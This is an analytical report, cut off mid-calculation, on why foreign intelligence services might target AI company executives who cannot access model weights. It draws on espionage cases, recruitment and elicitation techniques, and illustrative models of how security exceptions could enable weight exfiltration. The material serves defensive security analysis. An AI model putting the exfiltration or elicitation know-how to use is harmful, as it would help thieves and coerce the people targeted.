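# Why AI company leaders without access to model weights are espionage targets, and what vetting them adds

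## Model weights and the leaders who cannot open them

Model weights are the most valuable property of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Developers therefore let only a limited group of technical staff read or copy them, and many company leaders are not in that group. A finance chief, a head of policy or an outside director does not need to open the files to do their job, and often the chief executive does not either.

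"Leader" here means an executive or board member who has authority over an AI company but no technical permission to read or copy the model weights, unless otherwise stated. Foreign intelligence services still have reasons to pursue leaders, who know the company's plans and can change its rules. A government can respond by vetting leaders, which means checking their history, finances, conduct and foreign ties before and while they hold a position of trust. The company can guard their homes, devices and accounts, and set rules for their travel abroad.

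### Why a copy is valuable

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple calculations, and the weights are the numbers that the network applies at each step. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the numbers, many billions of them, until the outputs improve. The final weights are stored in a file. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, which dates from the time of Anthropic's early model Claude 2, put that model's file at about a terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

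The file is worth far more than the drive because, according to researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, the weights combine the results of computing power, prepared data and improved algorithms, each of them costly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes their definition, which adds that in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts that training cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a rival state with stolen weights could wipe out what may be years of technological lead. A thief could also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, then pass the altered version on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says such a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push developers towards caution.

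One counterargument is that stolen weights are less valuable if the model is expensive to run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which the computing power used for training levels off at about that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the power used to run models grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which would cost much more than training at the scale of a leading commercial service. The argument is sound if these assumptions hold, but it applies better to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers than to a spy agency that wants a model for a small number of hacking operations.

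The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It describes security across the industry as uneven. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, others have made no public commitment, and AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Technical access and authority

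Developers use overlapping controls to limit who can reach the weights and how much data can leave. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists a typical set for a lab that it models as a case study. Staff log in with physical security keys, from authorised devices that run only approved programs. More than one person must approve access to the most sensitive assets. The network has separate zones for material of different sensitivity, privileged sessions expire quickly, and a central team watches for unusual behaviour. The lab also caps how fast an employee's device can send data out. Because the weights file is so large, the cap gives the monitoring team time to notice a transfer. At ten megabits a second, for example, a terabyte would take about nine days to leave. The modelled lab designed its defences for non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders,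 not for nation-states or sophisticated insiders.

Being able to use a model is different from being able to copy it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The contractors could put questions to it, but nobody took the weights, and Anthropic could end the misuse by cutting off their access. A chief executive who talks to the company's newest unreleased model every day may have the same kind of technical access as those contractors.

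Technical access is permission on a computer system to read or copy the weights, while authority is power over the budgets, rules, staff and partners that surround the system. Anthropic's security policy once included a version of this distinction. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy as classing an insider as "basic" if they lack even temporary access to the systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" if they have standing access or can request time-limited access.

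A finance chief would normally be a basic insider under that definition. A chief executive is harder to classify, because someone who has no access but could ask a subordinate for it meets the definition of a sophisticated insider.

In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in the policy to narrow its ASL-3 standard, the tier of protections it was then introducing for its most capable models. The standard had previously excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. After the change, it excluded sophisticated insiders and, separately, any insider compromised by a state. Read literally, the amended standard did not cover a leader whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited or coerced, whatever that leader's technical permissions. A company can still act against a threat that its published standard leaves out.

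Leaders who cannot open the model weights can still affect their security. They may be able to approve exceptions to the company's security rules for a particular person, device, project or partner, and they may decide how many people the security team employs. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI dismissed members of its insider-risk team, whose work included keeping model weights from outsiders. OpenAI confirmed changes to the team. The account is second-hand and is not evidence of wrongdoing or weaker protection, but dismissing security staff is a management decision that doesn't require access to the weights.

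### Which powers each leader holds

Anthropic has published more than most companies about who makes its decisions. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or release plans that depend on it. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must also approve. The officer also reviews major contracts and monitors whether the policy has enough resources. None of these large powers over the model requires the ability to read its weights.

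The chief executive usually appoints the other chiefs and settles disputes between them, which matters in areas such as security. According to VentureBeat, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer at the time, was one of only three senior leaders who reported directly to chief executive Dario Amodei, and he oversaw everything from data protection to the physical security of the offices. A security chief writes or enforces the rules on access and knows where the defences are weak. Among leaders without permission to copy the weights, the security chief is closest to them, and in some companies may have that permission too.

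Finance chiefs control payments and budgets, and they know what the company spends on chips and data centres and when it will need more money. Policy chiefs deal with governments and know which officials the company talks to and what it is prepared to concede on regulation or export rules. Both work mostly with people outside the company, and neither job requires access to the weights.

Board members typically appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest commitments. Anthropic's board also approves changes to the scaling policy and receives the company's risk reports with internal criticism of them. The company may remove technical details and trade secrets from the versions it publishes. Many directors have their main job elsewhere. Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart in *Anthropic* lists as directors the chief executives of the drug company Novartis and the software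 company Confluent, a co-founder of Netflix, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under US rules for classified contracts, a company must have its most senior people, called "key management personnel", either cleared or formally excluded from classified information. Training a powerful model does not alone bring a developer under those rules.

Some founders and research chiefs have technical access to the weights because they still write code or direct training runs. Developers seldom publish who has this access, so the claim that a named leader lacks it is an inference from their job. That inference is much safer for a finance chief or an outside director than for a chief executive who founded the company and came from research. Anthropic does not treat rank as a reason for trust. It recommends that once AI can automate or greatly accelerate the work of whole research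 teams, developers restrict the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to bypass the rules on internal use of models.

At Meta, rank alone does not give someone entry to the Superintelligence Lab, the group that develops the company's most advanced models. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published on November 24, which found that the lab occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval before they visit, so someone at the company has the authority to grant it. The Financial Times relied on a person familiar with the company's plans, so the detail is credible but anonymously sourced. The rule also covers only physical entry. It does not settle who may read files on a server, and approved visitors may see nothing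 sensitive.

### AI companies as intelligence targets

The House Intelligence Committee heard testimony about spies in AI companies on July 21, 2026. The hearing was part of a yearlong review of how threats to the United States had changed since the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to the committee's *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told the committee that if you worked for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security advisor in President Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence, the work of detecting and thwarting foreign spying, had lagged far behind. Seth Jones's written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, described Chinese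 cyber campaigns against American companies as a way to skip the slow research stages of new technologies.

These are the judgments of experienced former officials, and the hearing produced no new case of a penetrated AI lab. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the same committee later in the year, David Feith called frontier labs prime targets and said that their employees travel, change jobs and work with outside contractors. His example of an insider was Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material. Because Ding was an engineer, his case supports concern about insiders generally but doesn't show how much a spy service could get from someone higher up.

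Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing, said people using false identities had already applied for jobs there and warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they were hired. Companies list many possible risks in such filings because leaving one out can bring lawsuits, but Anthropic says the false applications have actually happened.

The most quoted number comes from the security vendor CrowdStrike (2026), which in June 2026 attributed to China-linked groups more than 58% of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions it observed against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026. This percentage does not measure how many intrusions there were or what the intruders took. It also excludes criminals, who accounted for 65% of the operations that a person carried out manually inside a technology company's systems.

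TechInformed's *CrowdStrike China-linked groups drove 58% of state tech intrusions* (2026) gives the rest of the breakdown: 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia. It adds that CrowdStrike left out FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose members get remote IT jobs under invented identities, because its volume would have skewed the data. That group made up 47% of state-sponsored hands-on intrusions in the sector. The 47% and China's 58% may rest on different counts, but if they come from the same data, including the group would reduce China's share to about 31%.

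The count covers a sector that includes hardware, IT services, semiconductors and software, so it doesn't measure attacks on AI developers specifically. CrowdStrike named no victims (Insurance Journal, 2026), and China's embassy in Washington rejected the findings as smears. CrowdStrike also sells protection against the intrusions it counts, and it describes them differently to different audiences. In its research summary, it calls AI capabilities "likely a high-value target" for China-linked groups, but in its press release it presents the theft of AI capabilities as the purpose of the campaign (CrowdStrike, 2026). The figure is reasonable evidence that Chinese services work hard against technology firms, but it is weak evidence about frontier labs and includes no information about their executives or directors.

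So the general threat to AI companies is not enough to justify protecting their leaders. There must also be a reason for an intelligence service to pursue a finance chief or a director who cannot open the weights instead of an engineer who can. If there is, the next question is whether government vetting of the leader would help more than protecting the leader's accounts, devices and travel.

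## What a spy service gains from a leader without access

An intelligence service could gain four things from a leader who cannot access the weights: information, influence over decisions, a route to other people and systems, and weaker security at the company. Engineers can supply some of these too, and an engineer with the right permissions can also copy the weights. A service has limited staff and money, so a leader has to be worth the effort compared with an engineer.

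### Information

Leaders know a company's plans before it acts on them. A finance chief who has signed for a large order of chips knows roughly when the next big training run can start and how large it can be. A chief executive knows which partnerships are close to being signed and what terms the company would accept if the other side pushed. Both may also know which security weaknesses remain open, because staff have to ask them to fund the fixes.

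They also know what governments tell the company in private. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation, which means asking a model millions of questions and using the answers to build a copy of its behaviour. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of doing this through proxy accounts, and said the administration planned to share intelligence on the campaigns, including their tactics, with American AI companies. An executive briefed on this intelligence would know what the government had detected, which an engineer with full access to the weights might not. The people behind the campaigns could use that knowledge to drop exposed accounts and change their methods.

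The FBI's description of current recruitment methods also fits people who work on plans and policy. The law firm Steptoe summarised a video in which Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the bureau's counterintelligence division, described foreign officers and their proxies posing as online consulting companies. They may first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, and later for classified or proprietary information. A policy chief could write the analysis from memory. Rozhavsky's warning covered American companies and government bodies in general, so it is evidence of the method but doesn't show how often anyone tries it on AI executives.

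### Influence over decisions

Suppose an AI developer is choosing between two countries for a new data centre, and a foreign spy service has gradually built a relationship with one of its directors in order to exploit it. The director argues for the country the service prefers, and the rest of the board takes this as an ordinary business opinion. A policy chief under similar influence could soften the company's stance on chip export rules, which would change what legislators hear from the industry.

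The value of covertly influencing a leader is hard to estimate because foreign governments can also lobby openly. They can invite executives to conferences, offer cheap land and electricity, and invest in the company. Covert work adds only the influence that these open offers fail to win. Covert influence is also hard to detect. A company that sells abroad has commercial reasons to oppose export controls, so a leader's opposition to them is not evidence of foreign influence.

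### A route to other people and systems

Most engineers would ignore a stranger who asked to discuss how their company stores its models. They would probably agree to meet if a board member introduced the stranger as an adviser to an investor. The board member would not have to know that the adviser works for a spy service.

Leaders can also help a service choose its next target. A service can learn from a chief executive's calendar and ordinary conversation who runs the computing clusters, who is unhappy about pay and who is about to leave. Outside directors have contacts at other companies, so a relationship with one may lead to targets at several firms.

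### Weaker security

A leader can weaken security through budget decisions or by granting an exception to security rules. Budget decisions take effect slowly. If a chief executive delays hiring for the monitoring team by a year, staff take longer to read alerts, but the spy service still needs another person or a hacking operation to steal the weights.

A security exception can take effect the day a leader approves it. Under the cap of ten megabits a second on outgoing data, a terabyte takes about nine days to leave. If a leader approves one gigabit a second for a joint project with a partner, the same terabyte takes a little over two hours, and the monitoring team may not notice in time. The leader may sincerely believe that the project needs the speed. Requiring a second person to approve each exception would make this kind of theft harder.

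There appears to be no publicly documented case of a foreign service obtaining influence, introductions or a security exception from the leader of an AI company, and the 2026 allegations around Nvidia's chief executive are contested. The argument that a service could gain these three things therefore rests on what leaders have the power to do. Court cases provide some evidence for another gain, information.

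### Comparing a leader with an engineer

A simple formula puts the gains together:

V = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄ − C − R

V is the value of the target to the service. Each p is the chance of obtaining one of the four gains, and each w is what that gain is worth. C is the cost of the operation. R is the expected damage from exposure, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the harm discovery would do, such as expelled officers or tighter company rules. For an engineer with access, the sum needs one more term, for copying the weights directly.

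One compromised leader could provide several gains at once, and these can be added together as long as each is counted only once. For example, if a security exception leads to a theft of weights, the theft counts as a gain from weaker security and not also as a gain from the route to other systems.

The following numbers are illustrative, not drawn from data, and cover only the theft of weights. Suppose a service has a 0.10 chance of compromising a particular leader, whether by recruiting them or by taking over their accounts. If it succeeds, there is a 0.05 chance that the leader's authority gives it a path to the weights, and then a 0.30 chance that it finishes the theft before anyone notices. The chance of all three happening is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670.

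An engineer with access meets fewer strangers and has a smaller public profile, so suppose the chance of compromise is 0.05. But the engineer is already close to the weights, so suppose the chance of a path to them is 0.50. With the same 0.30 chance of escaping notice, the result is 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.0075, or about 1 in 130. That is five times the chance for the finance chief, so on these numbers a service that wanted only the weights would not target the finance chief.

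Several changes to the assumptions narrow the gap, and some reverse it:

| Change to the illustrative numbers | Leader | Engineer | Better target for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | 0.0075 | Engineer, by 5 times |
| Leader is twice as easy to compromise (0.20) | 0.0030 | 0.0075 | Engineer, by 2.5 times |
| A transfer approved by the leader usually escapes notice (0.90) | 0.0045 | 0.0075 | Engineer, by 1.7 times |
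| Leader can grant exceptions alone (path 0.30) | 0.0090 | 0.0075 | Leader, by 1.2 times |
| Engineer needs a colleague's approval to copy weights (path 0.10) | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | Equal |
| Engineer faces still stricter controls (path 0.05) | 0.0015 | 0.00075 | Leader, by 2 times |

With the other numbers unchanged, the leader becomes the better target once the chance that their authority opens a path rises above 0.25. That would require a company where an executive can override the security team more or less alone. Stricter controls on engineers would also make the leader the better target, but only if the company does not apply them to executives. A company that makes engineers get a colleague's approval would probably also want a second signature on a leader's exceptions, which would lower the leader's figure along with the engineer's. The leader is therefore the better target mainly in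 companies that control engineers tightly but do not hold executives to similar rules.

Elsewhere, the case for leaders as targets has to rest on the other gains. If the weights are worth 1,000 units to the service, trying to steal them through the leader is worth 1.5 units on average, and trying through the engineer is worth 7.5. The service compromises the leader one time in ten, so to close the gap of 6 units, everything else the leader provides must be worth 60 units, or 6% of the value of the weights.

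But an engineer also knows other useful things, and leaders may be harder and riskier to pursue. Suppose that the engineer's other information is worth 40 units. With a 0.05 chance of compromise, it adds 2 units to the expected gain from pursuing the engineer. Suppose also that pursuing the leader subtracts 3 more units than pursuing the engineer does, because executives have more protection and a failed approach to one would cause a bigger scandal. The other gains from compromising the leader must now be worth 110 units, or 11% of the value of the weights.

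A chief executive who talked freely for several years about plans, deals and government briefings could plausibly be worth that much. An outside director who attends four meetings a year might not be. If rivals can already obtain part of a model's capability by querying it and training on its answers (distillation), the weights are worth less to them. If the weights were worth 500 units instead of 1,000, the other gains from the leader would need to reach only 80.

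The formula treats each target separately, but a service can pursue a leader to find the right engineer, or approach several engineers one after another. A company may have many more engineers with access than senior executives, although each failed approach makes the security team more alert.

### Leon Ding and other employees with access

Ding, the former Google engineer, shows how much an employee can take without any authority over the company. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he copied confidential pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material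 to his own computer. By then he had founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven economic espionage counts from the January 2026 conviction because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The seven counts of trade-secret theft stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which is different from working for it. Chhabria also said that no trial evidence linked the people Ding worked with in China to the state.

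Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

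The case supports what the comparison says about engineers, with two qualifications. Ding took plans for hardware and software, not model weights. Although a Chinese technology company was courting him when the thefts began, the trial did not establish that a spy service was. Employees with access are attractive to foreign organisations that want technology, including some ordinary businesses.

Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, took material with a more direct military use. He transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, and some of the technology was for detecting nuclear missile launches. No finance chief could have memorized that much technical detail. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department.

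However, a list of convictions probably overstates the share of spying that involves engineers. An engineer who copies thousands of files to a personal account leaves a record that prosecutors can show a jury. A chief executive who says too much over dinner leaves no such record and may not have committed a crime. The court cases are therefore poor evidence of how often spy services seek out leaders, though they are good evidence that engineers steal files.

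One conviction does involve an employee on the business side, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships for Twitter in the Middle East. Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports that a jury found he had acted as an unregistered foreign agent. He took bribes to look up private information about Twitter users and pass it to Saudi officials. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* sets out the charges against him, another Twitter employee and a Saudi national. A foreign government was willing to pay someone whose job was managing relationships, but Abouammo could reach the user data himself, so he resembles an engineer with access more than a director without it.

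### The listening device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and OpenAI engineer. Federal prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint describes a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a conference-room television. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that the room was for executives and that Alfozan had been on a product team.

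The discovery was on September 30, according to the complaint. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, and the FBI alleges that the camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors did not say in the complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

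Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said investigators had found dozens of recorded meetings and conversations. They said that at least one involved representatives of a foreign government and that many included discussions that may contain trade secrets. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings and had sorted them by date and content. They also say that he was in regular contact by WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family about the kingdom's AI plans, and with representatives of a Saudi ministry.

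Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese-language account of CNBC's reporting. His lawyer argued in a motion for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

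In October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse held Alfozan without bail, citing a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay the whole bond, whatever the amount. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that they would argue for it at a hearing on December 3.

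Nobody has proved that Alfozan made the recordings, and the public evidence does not establish that any government asked for them. If the allegations are true, though, an OpenAI engineer took a considerable risk to hear what the company's executives were saying. He would have had little reason to do so if his own job had given him the same information. This is the best available evidence that leaders' conversations are worth stealing, and a copy of the weights would not reveal the alleged meeting with a foreign government.

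The OpenAI bugging case is weaker evidence that a service would try to recruit a leader. A hidden recorder captures a conversation without the cooperation of anyone in the room, and the alleged route to the executives was through an engineer. Vetting the executives would not have kept the recorder out. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

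### Plans that become public and leaders who lack technical detail

Much of what leaders know becomes public. Companies announce their models, data centres and partnerships, reporters often learn of them earlier, and publicly traded companies must disclose a good deal about their finances. A spy service would waste its money if it spent two years cultivating a finance chief to learn the date of a product launch.

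But advance knowledge can be valuable because it is early. A government that learns of a large chip order nine months before the announcement has nine months to place its own order, press the supplier or adjust its export rules. That fact loses almost all its value once the order is announced, but a leader who keeps talking will have new facts by then. Other information may never become public, such as a company's unfixed security weaknesses, the lowest terms it would accept in a negotiation and what officials told it in confidence. The objection therefore has considerable force for product and investment plans but very little for the rest.

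The other doubt is whether leaders understand the technology well enough to be useful, and for many of them it is justified. A policy chief could not reproduce a page of the chip documents that Ding took, and a spy service would need those documents to copy Google's hardware. Chief executives who came from research are an exception, and some of them may know as much as their engineers about the main ideas behind a new model.

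Even a non-technical leader may know which research directions the company has abandoned and which one has just received most of the computing power. A foreign laboratory with good engineers could save months by learning that, even without seeing any code. The leader can also name the people who know the details. This information is more useful to a country with strong AI researchers, who can do a lot with a hint, than to a country that lacks them and needs the files.

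## How an intelligence service cultivates a leader, and the Nvidia case

A foreign intelligence service can target a leader's accounts and devices, or it can cultivate the leader by gradually building a relationship, either directly or through someone acting for it. Most cultivation looks like ordinary business or friendship. The best-known suspected case in the AI industry involves Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Alice Huang, a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers. The two are not related. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, and nobody has proved it publicly.

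### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence officers commonly divide recruitment into five stages: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling. Randy Burkett described the cycle in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He was writing about people with access to government secrets, but a service can follow the same stages with a company leader.

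Spotting, the search for people who could provide what the service wants, is much easier with leaders than with engineers. A service has to work out which of a lab's many engineers can read the weights, but the company's website names its executives and directors, and conference programmes list when and where they will speak.

In the assessing stage, the service works out what the person could provide and what might persuade them to provide it. It can learn this from press interviews, share sales, court records and former colleagues. For example, a finance chief who expected to become chief executive but didn't may be resentful. The service would also want to know how much the leader can do alone, because a chief executive who needs a second signature for every security exception is less useful to it.

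Developing usually takes the longest. An officer, or someone working for the officer, gets to know the leader and gradually asks for more. The first request may be for an opinion on the chip market, the next for an introduction to a colleague. Each request the leader grants makes the next one seem normal. If the leader refuses one, the officer learns where the limits are while little is at risk.

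Recruiting, in the strict sense, is when the officer asks the person to work for the service. This is dangerous for the service because the person may refuse and report the approach. If the person agrees, the officer begins handling them, which means arranging meetings, asking for particular information, paying the source if necessary and setting up a safe way to communicate. Eventually the officer passes the source to a colleague or ends the relationship.

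The prosecution of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, documents the early stages of cultivation. According to the Justice Department, Xu used false names to approach experts at aviation companies. In March 2017 an employee of GE Aviation in Ohio received an invitation to give a talk at a Chinese university. He went, met Xu, who used a false name, and accepted a fee and payment for his travel. In January 2018 Xu asked him for technical specifications, and in February for a list of the files on his work computer. By then GE and the FBI were working together and controlled what the employee sent. Belgian police arrested Xu that April when he travelled to meet the employee, and an American court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

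Ten months passed between the invitation and the request for specifications. An executive might have found the invitation even less remarkable, because leaders receive invitations constantly and accepting some is part of the job. A chief executive also has no manager who would ask why a stranger is paying for the trip, only a board that may meet a few times a year. But assistants filter a chief executive's messages and colleagues sit in on many meetings, so it may take a service longer to get the leader alone.

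### Cooperation without knowledge

A service does not always need to recruit its source. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. He had set up a fake consulting company, advertised jobs and received more than 400 CVs. He then paid some Americans to write reports, telling them the reports were for clients in Asia and hiding who would really read them.

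The same approach could work on a leader, who might believe for years that they were talking to a friend, an investor or a customer. The service does not have to risk making an open request. The leader has no guilty secret and can truthfully deny ever working for a foreign government.

But the service gives up much of its control. An officer cannot ask an unwitting leader for a particular file, or explain which detail matters most, without arousing suspicion. The leader decides what to talk about and can stop at any time. Information and introductions are therefore the easiest of the four possible gains to obtain this way. Influence takes more patience, and a security exception would probably need a plausible business reason, such as a partner company's claim that it needs faster access to data.

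### Elicitation and business cover

Elicitation means drawing out information in ordinary conversation without openly asking for it. It works because people like to correct mistakes, return a confidence and appear well informed. An FBI brochure on common elicitation techniques describes bracketing, in which the questioner offers a high and a low figure to get a more exact one. A dinner companion might remark to a finance chief that the company must be getting between 50,000 and 300,000 new chips next year. The reply "nearer the top of that" is valuable, though the finance chief may feel they have given nothing away.

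Another technique is to say something false. If the companion tells a policy chief that a rival has overtaken the company, the chief may defend the company by hinting at an unreleased model. Flattery works similarly, because a leader praised for a clever deal may explain how they got it. The companion can also volunteer a supposed secret so that the leader feels obliged to offer one in return.

Each answer may be harmless alone. Suppose a director mentions that a new data centre will draw 300 megawatts, and the service already knows that each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The service can then work out that the centre will hold about 200,000 chips, a number the company may have been trying to keep secret.

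However, elicitation produces no documents, and people exaggerate in casual conversation. Chief executives are also practiced at deflecting reporters, investors and rivals who want the same information, though they are less guarded with someone they trust.

The person asking the questions needs a believable reason to keep meeting the leader, and a job in business can provide it. The FBI has warned about one form of this business cover, the fake consulting company. A customer or supplier has an even better reason, because the two companies have real business to discuss. A service may not have to invent a company if it can recruit someone who already works at a real one.

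China is not the only country interested in the method. The Washington Post reported in October that the Pentagon was planning a programme in which officers would pose as executives (Ma, 2026, *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage*). The Pentagon said the information was untrue. But Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, had said in September that the United States was expanding its espionage against China by targeting companies in fields such as AI, biotechnology and chips.

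### Why people cooperate

The traditional explanation for why people agree to spy is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. "Compromise" means the service holds something damaging over the person. Burkett thought this list too crude, since it treats people as a collection of weaknesses and explains little about how an officer wins them over. Instead, he proposed six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion. People tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, stay consistent with what they have already done, agree with people they like and follow what others do.

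Some of these motives fit leaders better than others. A bribe large enough to tempt an ordinary employee may mean nothing to a founder with billions of dollars in shares. Appealing to ego is more likely to work, because many leaders enjoy talking to someone who admires them and seems to understand their work. Favours may also work, because a director who has accepted an introduction to a wealthy investor will find it awkward to refuse a small request from the person who arranged it.

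Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, found that 80% of Americans caught spying since 1990 received no payment and 37% held no security clearance. Spying therefore requires neither money nor formal access to secrets. But two-thirds had volunteered, so a foreign officer had not patiently cultivated them. The study covers people the authorities caught, many of them in or close to government, so, like the court cases, it probably misses executives who merely talk too freely.

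### Romance and blackmail

In a honey trap, someone exploits a target's attraction to them to learn secrets, get close to other people or systems, or gain a hold over the target. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whose undercover work helped catch the spy Robert Hanssen, said in *Former FBI and CIA operatives explain how CEOs can spot spies* (Sataua, 2026) that romance can speed up cultivation. A business contact may need months to get a private dinner with a chief executive and would still have to explain an interest in their travel plans. A romantic partner doesn't need an excuse to ask, and may also be near the leader's phone and laptop when nobody else is there.

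A relationship of this kind can help an intelligence service even if the partner never asks about work, because a leader who wants to keep it secret can be blackmailed. But the leader may instead confess and go to the authorities, and a source who cooperates out of fear has every reason to give as little as possible. Blackmail also loses most of its force once the leader's family and employer know about the relationship. A company that dismisses anyone who reports an embarrassing relationship gives its staff a reason to stay silent, which helps the blackmailer.

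### Warning signs

O'Neill said an approach may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. The operative then looks for common ground and makes the executive feel important. O'Neill listed four warning signs: a relationship that moves unusually quickly, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets.

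The difficulty is that honest people do these things too. Salespeople ask to meet colleagues, investors ask persistent questions, and some genuine relationships move fast. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a leader's new contacts works for an intelligence service, that 60% of those people show a particular warning sign, and that 5% of everyone else shows it as well. The probability that a contact with the sign works for a service is then

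0.001 × 0.60 ÷ (0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.012,

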